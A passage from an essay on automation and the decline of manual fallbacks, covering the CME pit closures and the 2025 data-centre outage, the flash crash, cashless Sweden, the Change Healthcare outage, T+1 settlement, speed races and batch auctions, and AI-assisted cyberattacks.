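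CME closed most of its futures pits in July 2015, fifteen months after that outage. By then, the floors handled only 1% of total volume. A small group of brokers and traders asked the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, for a 90-day review. The CFTC declined because the closures were not "novel or complex", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chicago futures pits closing bell rings for last time*. The New York floor, which by then traded only options, closed at the end of 2016. CME Group (2016) justified this by saying that the floor's volume had fallen to 0.3% of the company's energy and metals trading. But a fallback is supposed to carry little volume on a normal day, so a low share doesn't show whether it is worth keeping.

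The remaining pits closed in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In May 2021 CME Group (2021) announced that most would never reopen. It also withdrew the full-size S&P 500 contract, which traded on the floor, and converted each remaining position into five E-minis. A return to the floor would therefore need new contracts and rules as well as new traders.

CME Group's page about the closures lists one exception, the pit for options on interest-rate futures. An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell at a set price. In May 2022 the pit moved to a room less than a tenth the size of the old floor, which an electricity company had bought for a substation. Late in 2022 the pit still handled 63% of trading in options linked to SOFR, an American overnight interest rate, according to Bloomberg's *CME's Last Open Outcry Pit Makes Leap to Post-Libor World*. CME has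 said it will keep floor trading as long as there is enough demand.

The pit survives because customers often want to trade several options at once, in more combinations than a screen can easily display. One maker of trading algorithms says it survives because brokers can send orders there without showing them on the electronic platform. The pit would be little use as a fallback for Globex. Pit traders deal in options on futures that trade only electronically, so if Globex stopped, they would lose the price they work from and the market where they hedge.

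### The ten-hour outage of November 2025

CME's matching engines are in a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, which CME sold to CyrusOne in 2016 and now rents. At 4:19 a.m. Chicago time on 27 November 2025, Thanksgiving Day, CyrusOne warned its clients of technical problems, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). At 8:41 that evening, CME told customers that its markets had halted.

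CyrusOne later said that the cooling system was overloaded because staff and contractors had not drained the cooling towers before freezing weather. CME said that the first repair attempts made things worse (Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). The temperature inside the data center passed 38°C.

The outage lasted more than ten hours, most of them on Friday 28 November. It stopped trading in futures on shares, government bonds, gold and oil, and disrupted a currency platform that CME owns. A fund manager in Singapore said his provider had to look for other ways to price options on share indices (Advisor Perspectives, *Frustration, Confusion Ripple Across Markets on CME Outage*, 2025). People could still trade American government bonds directly, but one portfolio manager found fewer on offer and wider gaps between buying and selling prices.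 Some firms that process trades for clients had to turn clients away (Clancy, *Chicago data centre outage forced clearers to turn away clients*, 2025). The holiday limited the damage, because trading in the United States would have been quiet anyway.

CME had a backup data centre near New York but chose not to use it, because its information suggested the outage would be short. Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb*, report that CME kept assuring clients of a fix in the "near term" as the hours passed. Switching sites would also have taken trading firms time and money, because they keep their equipment in or near the main site to save fractions of a second and would have had to set up elsewhere (Insurance Journal, *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage*, 2025).

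An operator that keeps expecting a repair within the hour will never start to move. It can avoid this by fixing a deadline in advance. Suppose moving takes three hours and the operator always starts after three hours of outage. If the repair comes sooner, it has lost nothing by waiting. Otherwise, trading resumes within six hours, twice as long as an immediate move would have taken. The outage therefore lasts at most twice as long as it would have with perfect foresight, however wrong the repair estimates are. This rule ignores the burden of the move on customers, which would justify a later deadline.

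CME has since planned more data centres and is moving Globex to Google's cloud. A recovery site in Dallas has been open for testing since June 2026, and CME expects customers to start testing a new site in Aurora in mid-2027 (CME Group, 2026).

### What a floor could not now reproduce

Reopening the pits would not have helped much that night, because they used to close in the afternoon. When Chicago had only pits, traders in Asia had to go elsewhere to trade during their own working day. They now expect Chicago prices at any hour, and since May 2026 CME's cryptocurrency futures have also traded through the weekend.

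Trading volume is a less decisive obstacle to bringing back floor trading than it looks. CME's customers traded an average of 28.1 million contracts a day in 2025, according to CME Group (2026), and a record 71.5 million on 23 November 2026. If the average deal were for two contracts and occupied two people for ten seconds, handling an average day's volume in a six-and-a-half-hour floor session would take about 12,000 people dealing without a break, and the record day would take about 30,000. According to MacKenzie, about 50,000 jobs were directly involved with Chicago's open-outcry exchanges in the late 1990s. A workforce of that size once existed, but most of the traders have left and one of the exchange buildings now holds a substation.

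The prices quoted between deals would be harder to reproduce. CME lists roughly 2,100 products, and programs revise their bids and offers in many of them whenever a related price moves. The E-mini became the market where American share prices respond first to general news, so firms use it to price individual shares and funds. CME's government bond futures trade on the same platform as the bonds themselves. A floor would have to supply prices to all the programs that rely on them, as well as to the people in the pit.

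Hedging also depends on continuous trading. A bank that sells an option usually protects itself by holding some of the underlying futures. The right number of futures changes as their price moves, so the bank has to keep adjusting. If it adjusts N times over the option's life, a standard approximation for an option whose set price equals the current price gives the typical size of its hedging error as

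$$\frac{0.89}{\sqrt{N}} \times \text{the price of the option}$$

This assumes that prices move without jumps and that trading is free. For a one-month option (21 trading days of 23 hours), it gives the following errors.

| How often the bank adjusts | Adjustments in a month | Typical error, as a share of the option's price |
|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 21 | 19% |
| Once an hour | 483 | 4% |
| Once a minute | 28,980 | 0.5% |

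A working trading floor could support hourly adjustments to hedges. Banks would have to charge more for options to cover the larger hedging error, but they could still sell them, as they did when everyone traded in pits. The danger is in switching from electronic trading, when banks already hold thousands of options priced on the assumption of constant adjustment.

### The flash crash and trading halts

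Automated trading can also stop without an outage, if the firms that run it all switch off their systems at once. This happened on 6 May 2010, during the flash crash. The CFTC investigated it jointly with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4 billion. According to the regulators' report, the program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. Trading firms' algorithms bought the contracts and then began to sell them quickly to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. MacKenzie is more cautious and considers it still unclear why the market stopped absorbing the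 sales.

The fall spread to shares. Many algorithms reached their built-in risk limits and stopped, and human supervisors switched off others. Each firm was sensibly protecting itself, but together they emptied the order books of many shares. In some, the only orders left were "stub quotes", placeholders at absurd prices that nobody expects to trade at. With no crowd of human dealers ready to buy at $30, shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent. Shares in the auction house Sotheby's rose from $34 to $99,999.99.

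An automatic safeguard at CME stopped the fall by halting E-mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:00 p.m. the market had recovered almost completely.

American regulators responded with more pauses. Each share now has a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% on either side for large companies. If the market in a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Market-wide circuit breakers, which date from after the 1987 crash, now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% breaker tripped four times in March 2020.

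These halts work because a short pause does little harm and gives people time to look for errors, find money and decide whether to buy. People therefore still have a part in a market crisis, but only because trading pauses long enough for them to act. Longer halts do more damage because investors cannot get out of losing positions or hedge them.

Pauses also add a new way for software to fail. Duffy blamed the 2014 outage on a program that should have switched itself off when one market reached its daily limit on price falls. It kept searching for trades in that market, where prices could not move, and brought down electronic trading in the others.

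### Where people still improve prices

The best evidence that floor traders are still useful comes from the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), which closed its floor on 23 March 2020 because of the pandemic and continued trading electronically. In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025) used a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change in the stocks affected by the closure and subtracts the change in a control group over the same period. Markets were in turmoil that month, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the effects of the pandemic to the closure. If trading costs had risen by 50% in the affected stocks and 45% in the control group, for example, the method would attribute only the extra five percentage points to the closure.

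They found that closing the floor widened spreads, the gaps between the best buying and selling prices, and made pricing errors larger. According to the University at Buffalo (2023), where Roesch works, an earlier version of the study put the rise in pricing errors at 2 to 6%. The results could be misleading if the pandemic affected the two groups of companies differently, but the floor reopened in two stages with different characteristics, which gave the researchers further comparisons. These suggested that people share information face to face that electronic trading does not convey. Roesch also notes that customers can give a floor broker some discretion over how to handle an order.

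The NYSE's own study found that floor traders narrow spreads and calm prices, especially at the end of the day, and save investors millions of dollars daily. The exchange has an obvious interest in that result, though the independent study's findings agree with it. However, the NYSE did not lose significant market share while its floor was closed, according to the Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* (2020). Prices were a little worse without the floor traders, but trading stopped altogether when the computers in Aurora went down. The NYSE study therefore supports keeping people alongside the machines, but it doesn't show that people could replace the machines.

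People matter most in trades that are large or complicated and fairly rare. The options exchange Cboe still has more than 300 people on its Chicago floor (Cboe, 2026), and in 2022 the floor handled about 30% of trading in its S&P 500 options. CME allows block trades, large deals that two parties negotiate privately and then register with the exchange. These make up more than 75% of volume in one of its interest-rate futures, according to CME Group's *Liquidity Unconstrained by Open Interest* (2026).

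Negotiated trades come closest to a manual fallback, since two dealers can agree a price by telephone without a matching engine. But dealers normally start from the price on the screen, and on 28 November 2025 the screens had frozen. Dealers can still trade without that price, but they have to estimate it and allow a wider margin for error.

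## Counterparties that no longer accept manual dealings

When the screens freeze, two dealers can still trade by telephone because each can reach a person able to agree a price. Many other transactions no longer involve such a person. The payment company's bank, for example, took only signed files. A firm can keep everything it needs to work by hand and still be unable to go back to it, because its banks, suppliers and customers have stopped accepting manual dealings.

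### Going back alone

Suppose that dealing with its counterparties by machine is worth b to a firm. Dealing by hand would be worth a if all of them accepted it, but only a share s do, so it is worth a × s. Going back alone pays only if

$$s > \frac{b}{a}$$

Suppose manual operation is worth a = 1.2 to a firm when all its counterparties accept manual dealings, and automated operation is worth b = 1. Going back to manual operation then benefits the firm only if s, the share of its counterparties that accept manual dealings, exceeds 83%. A firm with 20 equally important counterparties would need at least 17 that still take paper or phone calls. If all firms went back together, s would be 100% and each would gain 20%. But if only half of its counterparties accept manual dealings, a firm that goes back alone loses 40%, so no firm does.

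Setting a above b favors manual work. That might be right if the software's supplier has raised its prices or the software's errors turn out to be expensive. But for most routine transactions b is surely higher, and firms stay automated because they prefer to, whether or not their counterparties accept manual dealings.

During an outage the machine earns nothing, so working by hand is better whenever s, the share of counterparties that accept manual dealings, is above zero. But the firm has to pay for its fallback in advance. Suppose the machine fails 1% of the time, working by hand with every counterparty would rescue half of normal income, and keeping the fallback ready costs 0.3% of income. If all counterparties accept manual dealings, the fallback saves 0.5% of income and is worth keeping. If only half do, it saves 0.25% and the firm drops it. The break-even is at 60%. Every firm that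 drops its fallback lowers s for the others, so firms can drop their fallbacks one after another even if all of them would like to keep them.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied the same trap in the adoption of technical standards. They call it excess inertia when an industry stays with a standard although a better one is available. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), they show that this cannot happen if firms have identical preferences and complete information. In the example above, suppose the firms decide in turn and can see each other's choices. The last firm will go back if all the others have, because 1.2 is more than 1. The firm before it knows this and goes back too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier firm.

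Excess inertia can occur when firms have incomplete information. Suppose two firms deal only with each other, and each is unsure whether the other would prefer manual work. Switching to manual work first is worthwhile only if 1.2 times the chance that the other will follow exceeds 1, so that chance has to be above 83%. If each firm puts it at 80%, neither switches, even when both want to. Two firms might settle this by talking, but a conversation among thousands is much harder to arrange.

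The losses from moving first are also an obstacle. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, find that when a switch has to be gradual, those who move early bear most of the temporary losses from incompatibility. Suppose ten firms deal equally with each other and return to manual dealings one per month, and none accepts them at the start. The first to move loses more than four months' income over its first eight months and breaks even after two and a half years. The last gains 20% from its first day. Every firm would therefore like to be last, and a firm without savings could not afford to be first even if it were certain that the others would follow.

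The 1986 paper also describes the opposite danger, "excess momentum", in which a group switches too readily and strands those who depend on the old standard.

### Cash in Sweden

In 2025 only 5% of Swedes said they had paid cash for their last purchase in a shop, down from 40% fifteen years earlier, according to the *Payments Report 2026* from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. Cash works without a network, so a shop has some reason to keep taking it. But secure collection, counting and the risk of robbery cost a shop almost as much when fewer customers use it. Jonas Hedman, a professor quoted in the Marshall Society's *Marshall's Thoughts*, studied Swedish merchants and found that handling cash costs more than the profit on cash sales once cash falls below 7% of payments. The small businesses that still take cash told the Riksbank that it makes up about 7% of their payments.

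When one shop stops taking cash, its customers have less reason to carry any, so cash sales fall at other shops. In 2017, 97% of merchants took cash. Arvinson (2018) forecast from a survey that half would have stopped by 2025, and thought the share would probably be higher because the forecast left out this feedback. The forecast was too high. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2025* found that 71% of small businesses took cash, and 67% did a year later.

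*Old Soldiers Never Die*, a 2024 workshop paper, defines a society as cash-free when cash is no longer generally accepted. It dates this in Sweden to 24 March 2023 and describes the development as seemingly irreversible. In 2017, Hedman had estimated that the average merchant would find it rational to stop taking cash on that same date. Since two-thirds of small businesses were still taking cash two and a half years after that date, I would treat it as a forecast that proved too early.

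A shop that has stopped accepting cash and wants to start again would find it harder to get change and deposit its takings than to handle cash at the till. Swedish banks have largely stopped providing cash services to businesses, leaving the work almost entirely to one transport company, Loomis, according to Finextra's *Sweden's central bank threatens banks with legislation to protect access to cash*. The Riksbank reports that deposit machines take only about SEK 500 to 1,000 a day (roughly €45 to €90) and no coins, and that cash machines don't dispense the coins and small notes a till needs. A shop that took SEK 10,000 a day in cash and used such a deposit machine would have at least SEK 9,000 left on the premises every evening. Security is the main reason shops give for no longer accepting cash.

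The rest of the cash system also has little spare capacity. In mid-2025 Bankomat, the company that runs the banks' cash machines, took over its own cash transport from Loomis. At times between May and September, up to 30% of its machines were out of service, and some counties had only one or a few working.

This change has stranded people without a bank account. They can pay a bill over the counter at only 32 places in the country, 95% fewer than in 2017, and each payment can cost up to SEK 200.

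A bank that wanted to return to paper would be worse off than the shop, because it could not send other banks a bundle of paper slips. Swedish banks exchange ordinary transfers through a clearing company, Bankgirot, at twelve fixed times, soon to be ten. The financial regulator has told the large banks that own Bankgirot to adopt ISO 20022, a standard format for payment messages, by December 2026. Clerks could type these messages, but slowly, and any they had not finished would have to wait for the next clearing.

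### Keeping several ways to pay

Sweden's policy is to keep several ways of paying available, so that one works when another fails, rather than to go back to cash. In 2025 offline card payment was limited and did not work for contactless cards or phones, according to Finextra's *Sweden's Riksbank works on offline payments in contingency planning for war outbreak*. Since 1 July 2026 many Swedish cards have worked without a data connection for food, medicine and fuel, if the customer has the physical card and knows the PIN, according to mobiFlip's *Schweden vollzieht die Bargeld-Wende*. The Riksbank is also looking into an offline version of Swish, the banks' mobile payment service, which 91% of Swedes had used in the month before its survey.

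Some existing fallbacks may not work. In the Riksbank's survey, 86% of small businesses said they could take payments if their usual internet connection failed, and they most often named cash and Swish. But Swish also needs an internet connection. A shop with mobile data as a second connection could still use Swish in a local fault, but not if the mobile network went down too.

Cash does not help if a shop cannot ring up a sale. In 2021 a cyberattack disabled the tills of the Swedish supermarket chain Coop, so about 800 stores could not sell even to customers with cash.

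The Riksbank advises every adult to keep around SEK 1,000 in cash at home and asks households to pay with cash regularly so that the cash-handling system survives. The advice is sensible, but it faces the problem in the model, because each household would accept a small inconvenience for a benefit that goes almost entirely to others. Seven in ten people say they could manage without cash, though almost half dislike its decline.

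Parliament therefore passed a law, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om skyldighet för livsmedelsbutiker och apotek att ta emot kontant betalning* (2026), that has required food shops and pharmacies to take cash at staffed tills since 1 July 2026. The duty covers payments up to a tenth of an official price index amount (just under SEK 6,000) and no more than 25 coins. A shop is exempt if taking cash would make it unsafe or force it to close.

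The duty on shops to take cash will probably change little. Social Democrats in the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, pointed out that 97% of food shops already took it. Dagens PS's *Trots ny lag* (2026) reports that nobody supervises compliance or punishes a refusal, and that one of Coop's 800 shops is staying cash-free after repeated robberies. In the same article, the trade's preparedness officer complains that a few firms will bear the cost of the whole cash system.

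The duty on banks is more useful because it covers things a shop could not arrange for itself. The Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)* lists services that let companies get change and deposit their takings, and places where consumers can deposit cash. If banks provide these properly, a shop could start taking cash again without waiting for anyone else to do so.

### American medical claims

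Most doctors and hospitals in the United States send insurance claims through a clearinghouse, a company that checks each claim, puts it in the format the insurer's computers require and passes it on. Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group, was one of the largest clearinghouses and handled about 15 billion transactions a year. On 21 February 2024 it disconnected its systems after a ransomware attack.

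The providers still had working computers and staff, but they could not switch to another clearinghouse right away, because each new connection has to be set up and tested with the insurers it reaches. Claims went unpaid until a new connection was ready, and small practices had less money to fall back on than large hospitals.

Paper was a poor substitute even where the insurer accepted it. In early March the federal government told the contractors for Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, to accept paper claims from providers who needed to send them. But Medicare normally waits at least four weeks to pay a paper claim, compared with two for an electronic one. A practice that billed $100,000 a month and switched entirely to paper would have needed roughly $50,000 more in cash to cover the extra two weeks. The instruction did not bind private insurers. Many practices instead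 typed claims one at a time into insurers' websites, which took extra staff time.

Many providers survived on cash from UnitedHealth, which lent them several billion dollars, and Medicare, which advanced more than $3 billion against future claims. In the time-to-survive calculation for supply chains, the loans raised S, while the manual routes added only a little to m. Recovery eventually came from other clearinghouses and the repair of Change's own systems, and nobody returned to paper permanently.

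### Settling trades in one day

When a fund buys shares on an American exchange, the shares and the money change hands later, at settlement. Settlement took three business days until 2017, then two until 28 May 2024. It now takes one, an arrangement known as T+1.

Before the trade settles, the fund's manager must tell the broker how to divide the purchase among the manager's funds. The broker sends back the details, and the manager, or a bank acting for the manager, affirms that they are correct. Affirmation used to be due by 11:30 the next morning. Trades must now be affirmed by 9 p.m. on the day of the trade, five hours after the market closes, to be included in overnight processing.

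If a firm's staff spent ten minutes on each of 5,000 trades a day, they would need 833 hours, and finishing within five hours would take 167 people. If software handles 97% of the trades and leaves staff with the 150 that don't match, five people are enough. People can therefore still be part of the process, as long as they deal only with exceptions. Steps that relied on the following morning no longer fit into those five hours, such as emailing a spreadsheet of allocations overnight or telephoning the other side about a discrepancy once its office opened.

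Investors abroad have even less time. A European fund needs dollars to pay for American shares, and CLS, the main system for settling currency trades safely, has its deadline at midnight in central Europe, which is 6 p.m. in New York, two hours after the stock market closes. Some funds now buy their dollars before they know exactly how many they need, and others have moved the work to staff in America.

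The change went smoothly, and the shorter wait leaves less time for either side to go bankrupt before paying. A trade that misses the deadline can still settle the next day for a higher fee, so one late night does not exclude a firm.

The American rule lets the two sides of a trade agree on a later settlement date, so a firm that wanted more time permanently could ask for it. But a seller who wants the money the next day has little reason to wait for a slow buyer, and a buyer who has already promised the shares to somebody else cannot wait. The European Union, Britain and Switzerland also plan to move to one-day settlement in October 2027, after which fewer foreign firms will be used to a longer wait.

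### Leaders and converters

The 83% threshold applies only when each firm decides alone. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists three other ways products become compatible: negotiation in a standards body, following a leader, and using converters or several systems side by side.

A state can act as the leader by setting a date. Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on 3 September 1967, which no driver could have started alone. The one-day settlement rule moved thousands of American firms overnight in the same way, and a regulator could in principle move them back. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading for everyone in the second half of 1968, when it closed on Wednesdays so that brokers' clerks could catch up on the paperwork from a much smaller volume of trades than today's.

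Moving everyone at once solves the coordination problem but not the others. Someone would still have to find the 167 clerks, and a state that forced firms back when b was higher than a would make them all poorer. A state can also move only the counterparties it governs. If the United States returned to three-day settlement, a foreign fund would have two sets of deadlines to meet.

A converter turns manual dealings into a form that other firms' systems accept, so one firm can return to manual work without the others. If the converter charges a fee f on each unit of business with counterparties that refuse manual dealings, and s is the share that still accept them, returning alone is worth a − (1 − s)f. With a = 1.2, b = 1 and half the counterparties refusing, returning is worthwhile if the fee is below 0.4. If every counterparty refuses, the fee must be below 0.2. Sweden's postal giro does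 this for bills: the customer posts a paper form and the bank makes an ordinary payment. Not every bank offers the service, and it costs more than paying online.

When volumes are large, the converter between a firm and its counterparties is itself a computer system. Change Healthcare translated between thousands of providers and the insurers, and when it stopped, both sides' systems still worked but had no way to reach each other. A firm that goes back to manual work through a converter can keep two to choose from, because with only one it has just moved its dependence on software to another company.

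All of these systems ran on conventional software, not modern AI. Language models could make converters much cheaper, because they can read a letter and fill in the fields that a bank or insurer requires. They could also lead more counterparties to accept only digital dealings. The Riksbank describes AI agents that buy things, such as concert tickets the moment they go on sale, within limits their user has approved in advance. It considers these agents to be at an early stage. A shop that came to depend on sales to them could not make those sales through a cash till.

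## Rivals and attackers that operate at machine speed

A firm that goes back to manual work on its own may find that nobody will do business with it. Rivals that compete on speed, however, will do business with it and profit at its expense. The fastest opponent in such a contest sets the speed that everyone else needs, so no side can safely slow down alone, even if all of them would prefer a slower contest.

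### The payoffs of a speed race

Suppose two trading firms compete for opportunities worth 10 a year in total, and each opportunity goes to whichever firm reaches the exchange first. If they are equally fast, each wins half. Faster equipment costs 3 a year, and a firm that has it wins every opportunity if its rival doesn't have it.

| | Rival stays slow | Rival buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| You stay slow | You 5, rival 5 | You 0, rival 7 |
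| You buy speed | You 7, rival 0 | You 2, rival 2 |

Buying speed pays better whatever the rival does. A firm that buys it gets 7 instead of 5 if the rival doesn't buy, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival does. So both firms buy it and get 2 each, when they could have had 5 each. Together they spend 6 a year, and neither is faster than the other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The race starts only if speed costs less than half the prize. If the prize is 10 and the equipment costs 6, a firm that buys it makes 4 against a slow rival, less than the 5 it already had. Cheaper equipment can therefore start a race that wasn't worthwhile before.

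A firm gains by accepting manual dealings again when others do, but in a speed race the last fast firm stays fast because slow rivals are easy to beat. Firms in a race that slow down together also need some way to stop each other from speeding up again.

### Races on stock exchanges

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Cramton, Budish and Shim) attributes the race for speed to the continuous order book, where an exchange handles orders one at a time as they arrive. Human traders used a similar rule for a long time without much trouble, but computers apply it far more literally.

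Suppose a market maker, a firm that makes money by posting standing bids and offers, is offering shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 at $100.01. The index futures jump in Chicago, and the fund is now worth $100.05. Every firm with a fast connection sees this at the same moment. The market maker sends a cancellation, the others send orders to buy at the old price, and the exchange has to process one message first. If the market maker is one of six equally fast firms, its cancellation is processed first only one time in six. The firms all have the same information, so the profit comes entirely from the order in which the exchange processes their messages. The market maker makes up for its losses by widening the gap between its bids and offers, which makes trading more expensive for ordinary investors.

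Ordinary market data leave out failed orders, so they don't show these races. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and a person needs at least 25,000 times as long to press a button. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than the loser's, but random variation in the exchange's computers put it first.

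The average race was worth only about £2, and the races in each stock added up to roughly £1,000 a day. But races made up 22% of trading volume, or 44% under the broadest definition tried, and they cost investors about £5 for every £100,000 traded outside them. Aquilina and his colleagues estimate that eliminating races would cut the cost of trading immediately by 17%, and that the sums at stake in the world's stock markets come to about $5 billion a year. The global figure is rough because it extrapolates from one exchange's 2015 data. Still, the data make it hard to accept one industry lobbyist's claim that widespread races of this kind are a myth.

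### Batch auctions

Cramton and his colleagues propose that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, which would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then trade them all at one price. In the example, the market maker would have the rest of the interval after the news breaks to cancel its offer. If it failed to, the other firms would have to outbid each other for the shares, and the price would rise towards $100.05. A firm with a head start of 10 millionths of a second would benefit only if the news broke in the last 10 millionths of a second of the interval, which happens one time in 10,000.

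Auctions held ten times a second would end the race between machines, but people still couldn't compete. A trader who needs two seconds longer than a machine to read the news and act would always miss the next auction. If the auctions came every five seconds, the trader would miss the next one 40% of the time, and if they came once a minute, 3% of the time. An exchange could make the market slow enough for people by choosing a long interval.

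However, long intervals between auctions delay trading. Aldridge (2026) points out in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that traders can't trade on news that arrives just after one auction until the next. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) adds that traders in a batch auction have to wait even when they are in a hurry, and can't be sure their orders will trade.

The best evidence comes from Taiwan, whose stock exchange switched from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares the 100 largest Taiwanese shares with a control group in South Korea. As the theory predicts, market makers lost more to faster traders after the switch. Trading costs rose in the busiest shares and stayed about the same in the quietest, where other costs fell enough to compensate.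 Prices became more accurate on some measures and less so on others.

Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion from the same event, reporting narrower spreads and better prices than in Hong Kong. The firm is a large high-frequency trader and would lose income under batch auctions. But an academic study that Aldridge describes also found gains from continuous trading, mostly for the shares of small and medium-sized companies, with little effect on the largest. Faster traders took more of those gains, and individual investors in smaller shares lost more than before.

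The two academic findings are compatible. Batching helps in busy shares, where races are common, but in quiet shares the waiting does more harm than the races did. Every study also had to correct for the pandemic, which was beginning when the switch happened. Taiwan's auctions were 50 times slower than the ones Cramton and his colleagues suggest, so the evidence is more relevant to a market slow enough for people than to their proposal.

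In Europe, auctions of this kind run alongside continuous trading. ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, found that continuous trading on public exchanges declined between 2022 and 2025 while frequent batch auctions and some other methods grew. These auctions made up 13% of share trading in April 2026, against 52% for continuous trading, according to Virtu's *EU Market Structure Monthly* (2026), which covers Europe, the Middle East and Africa. But Aldridge reports that when ESMA reviewed the auctions in 2019, 99.9% of their orders took their price from elsewhere, mostly from the continuous markets. The auctions can't end the race in those markets if they copy their prices.

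No major exchange had replaced continuous trading with batch auctions when *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) reviewed the idea. Exchanges earn money from trading volume, and Indriawan and his colleagues found that continuous trading increased it, so exchanges have little reason to change. A regulator would probably have to force them. If it did, cheating would be difficult, because the exchange's computer handles every order and applies the rule.

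### Intrusions that take three hours

Nobody can impose an interval on criminals who attack computer networks. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned companies about ARTEX, a program in which AI agents built on language models carry out much of an intrusion with little human input. Most of the trading software above does not use this kind of AI. ARTEX's developer released it in July for authorised security testing, and attackers have used it since at least August. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to administrator-level access in under three hours, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026).

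Three hours is plenty of time for someone on watch to respond, since cutting off a suspicious account takes a minute or two. But if a company's security staff work from nine to five on weekdays, a three-hour intrusion that starts at a random moment has a 67% chance of falling entirely outside working hours. Covering one post around the clock takes more than four full-time people, before allowing for holidays and illness.

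Round-the-clock staff can also fall behind, because the same program lets an attacker pursue many targets at once. Suppose five analysts can each check two alerts an hour, and automated probing raises the number of alerts to 100 an hour. The backlog grows by 90 an hour. After only 20 minutes, a new alert has to wait three hours, and by then the fastest intruders have finished. NATS faced the same throughput cliff with its flight plans, and it is why large companies let software sort the alerts.

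The evidence on ARTEX shows the scale of the attempts better than their success. The FBI linked it to the theft of personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and to an attack on a cloud backup service that led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 of its customers. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) stresses that the sign-ins were attempts, not confirmed breaches. Amazon saw what appeared to be ARTEX agents attack its decoy systems, but said it could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere.

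### The rush to install updates

Software companies fix security flaws by releasing updates, but an update also gives attackers a clue to the flaw. Three days after the FBI's alert, Google warned that attackers were using AI to identify the flaw an update had fixed and build an attack that exploits it, without human involvement. Customers are exposed if they have not installed the update by the time the fastest attacker is ready.

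That deadline can make it too risky to wait for people to test updates. Suppose that testing takes five days and catches the 2% of updates that would break a company's systems, and that a breakdown and an attack would do similar damage. If an attacker has a 0.1% chance of exploiting the flaw on any given day, waiting adds a risk of about 0.5%, so testing is worthwhile. If AI raises the daily chance to 1%, waiting adds almost 5%, and the company does better to install every update immediately and accept the 2% risk of a breakdown.

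Senator Mark Warner thinks something like this contributed to the run of American technology failures in November 2026, which hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the FAA. He said AI was finding flaws at unprecedented speed and the pressure to fix them all at once was straining systems built for a slower pace, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*. The Director of National Intelligence also blamed organisations' patching and upgrading of old systems, though he didn't mention AI. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet tied any particular failure to a rushed security fix, and JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug for its own.

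### Defence without a race

A defender does not have to match an attacker's speed at every step, because speed doesn't help against a system the attacker can't reach. The FBI advised organisations to list every application they expose to the internet, including old and forgotten ones, and to allow access to administrative controls only from trusted networks. It also recommended giving each program only the permissions it needs and limiting how many requests a service will answer in a given time.

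Limiting how fast each account can retrieve records can give people days to react. Copying 67,000 customer records at 100 a second takes about 11 minutes. At a limit of ten records a minute per account, it takes nearly five days, and few clerks would notice the restriction. An attacker who controls several accounts could go faster but would also be easier to spot. Like an exchange that runs batch auctions, the defender reduces the advantage of speed, and it can do this on its own systems without anyone else's agreement.

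Companies can also leave fast actions to software when a person can undo them later. If a program wrongly locks an account at three in the morning, for example, the account's owner loses a few hours of work.

Isolation has drawbacks. Engineers can't repair a system from home if it accepts commands only from inside the building, and isolation doesn't protect against the operator's own mistakes. The National Security Agency's internal network, which has no connection to the public internet, failed during routine maintenance in the same week as the other outages. Isolation also gets harder as suppliers stop selling equipment that works offline. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford, told the Los Angeles Times that he could not buy a new refrigerator without Wi-Fi. A month earlier, hackers had taken remote control of refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets and spoiled the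 food.

Many companies plan to call in outside specialists after an attack. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) warns that these specialists may not be available when attacks surge. A company that relies on them as its manual fallback has to compete for them with every other company under attack.

### Automatic weapons

A warship can't undo a missile launch, and it may have less than a minute to decide on one. Anti-ship missiles fly low to stay below the horizon for as long as possible. A radar at height h₁ metres can see a missile at height h₂ metres from a distance in kilometres of about

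$$d = 4.12\left(\sqrt{h_1}+\sqrt{h_2}\right)$$

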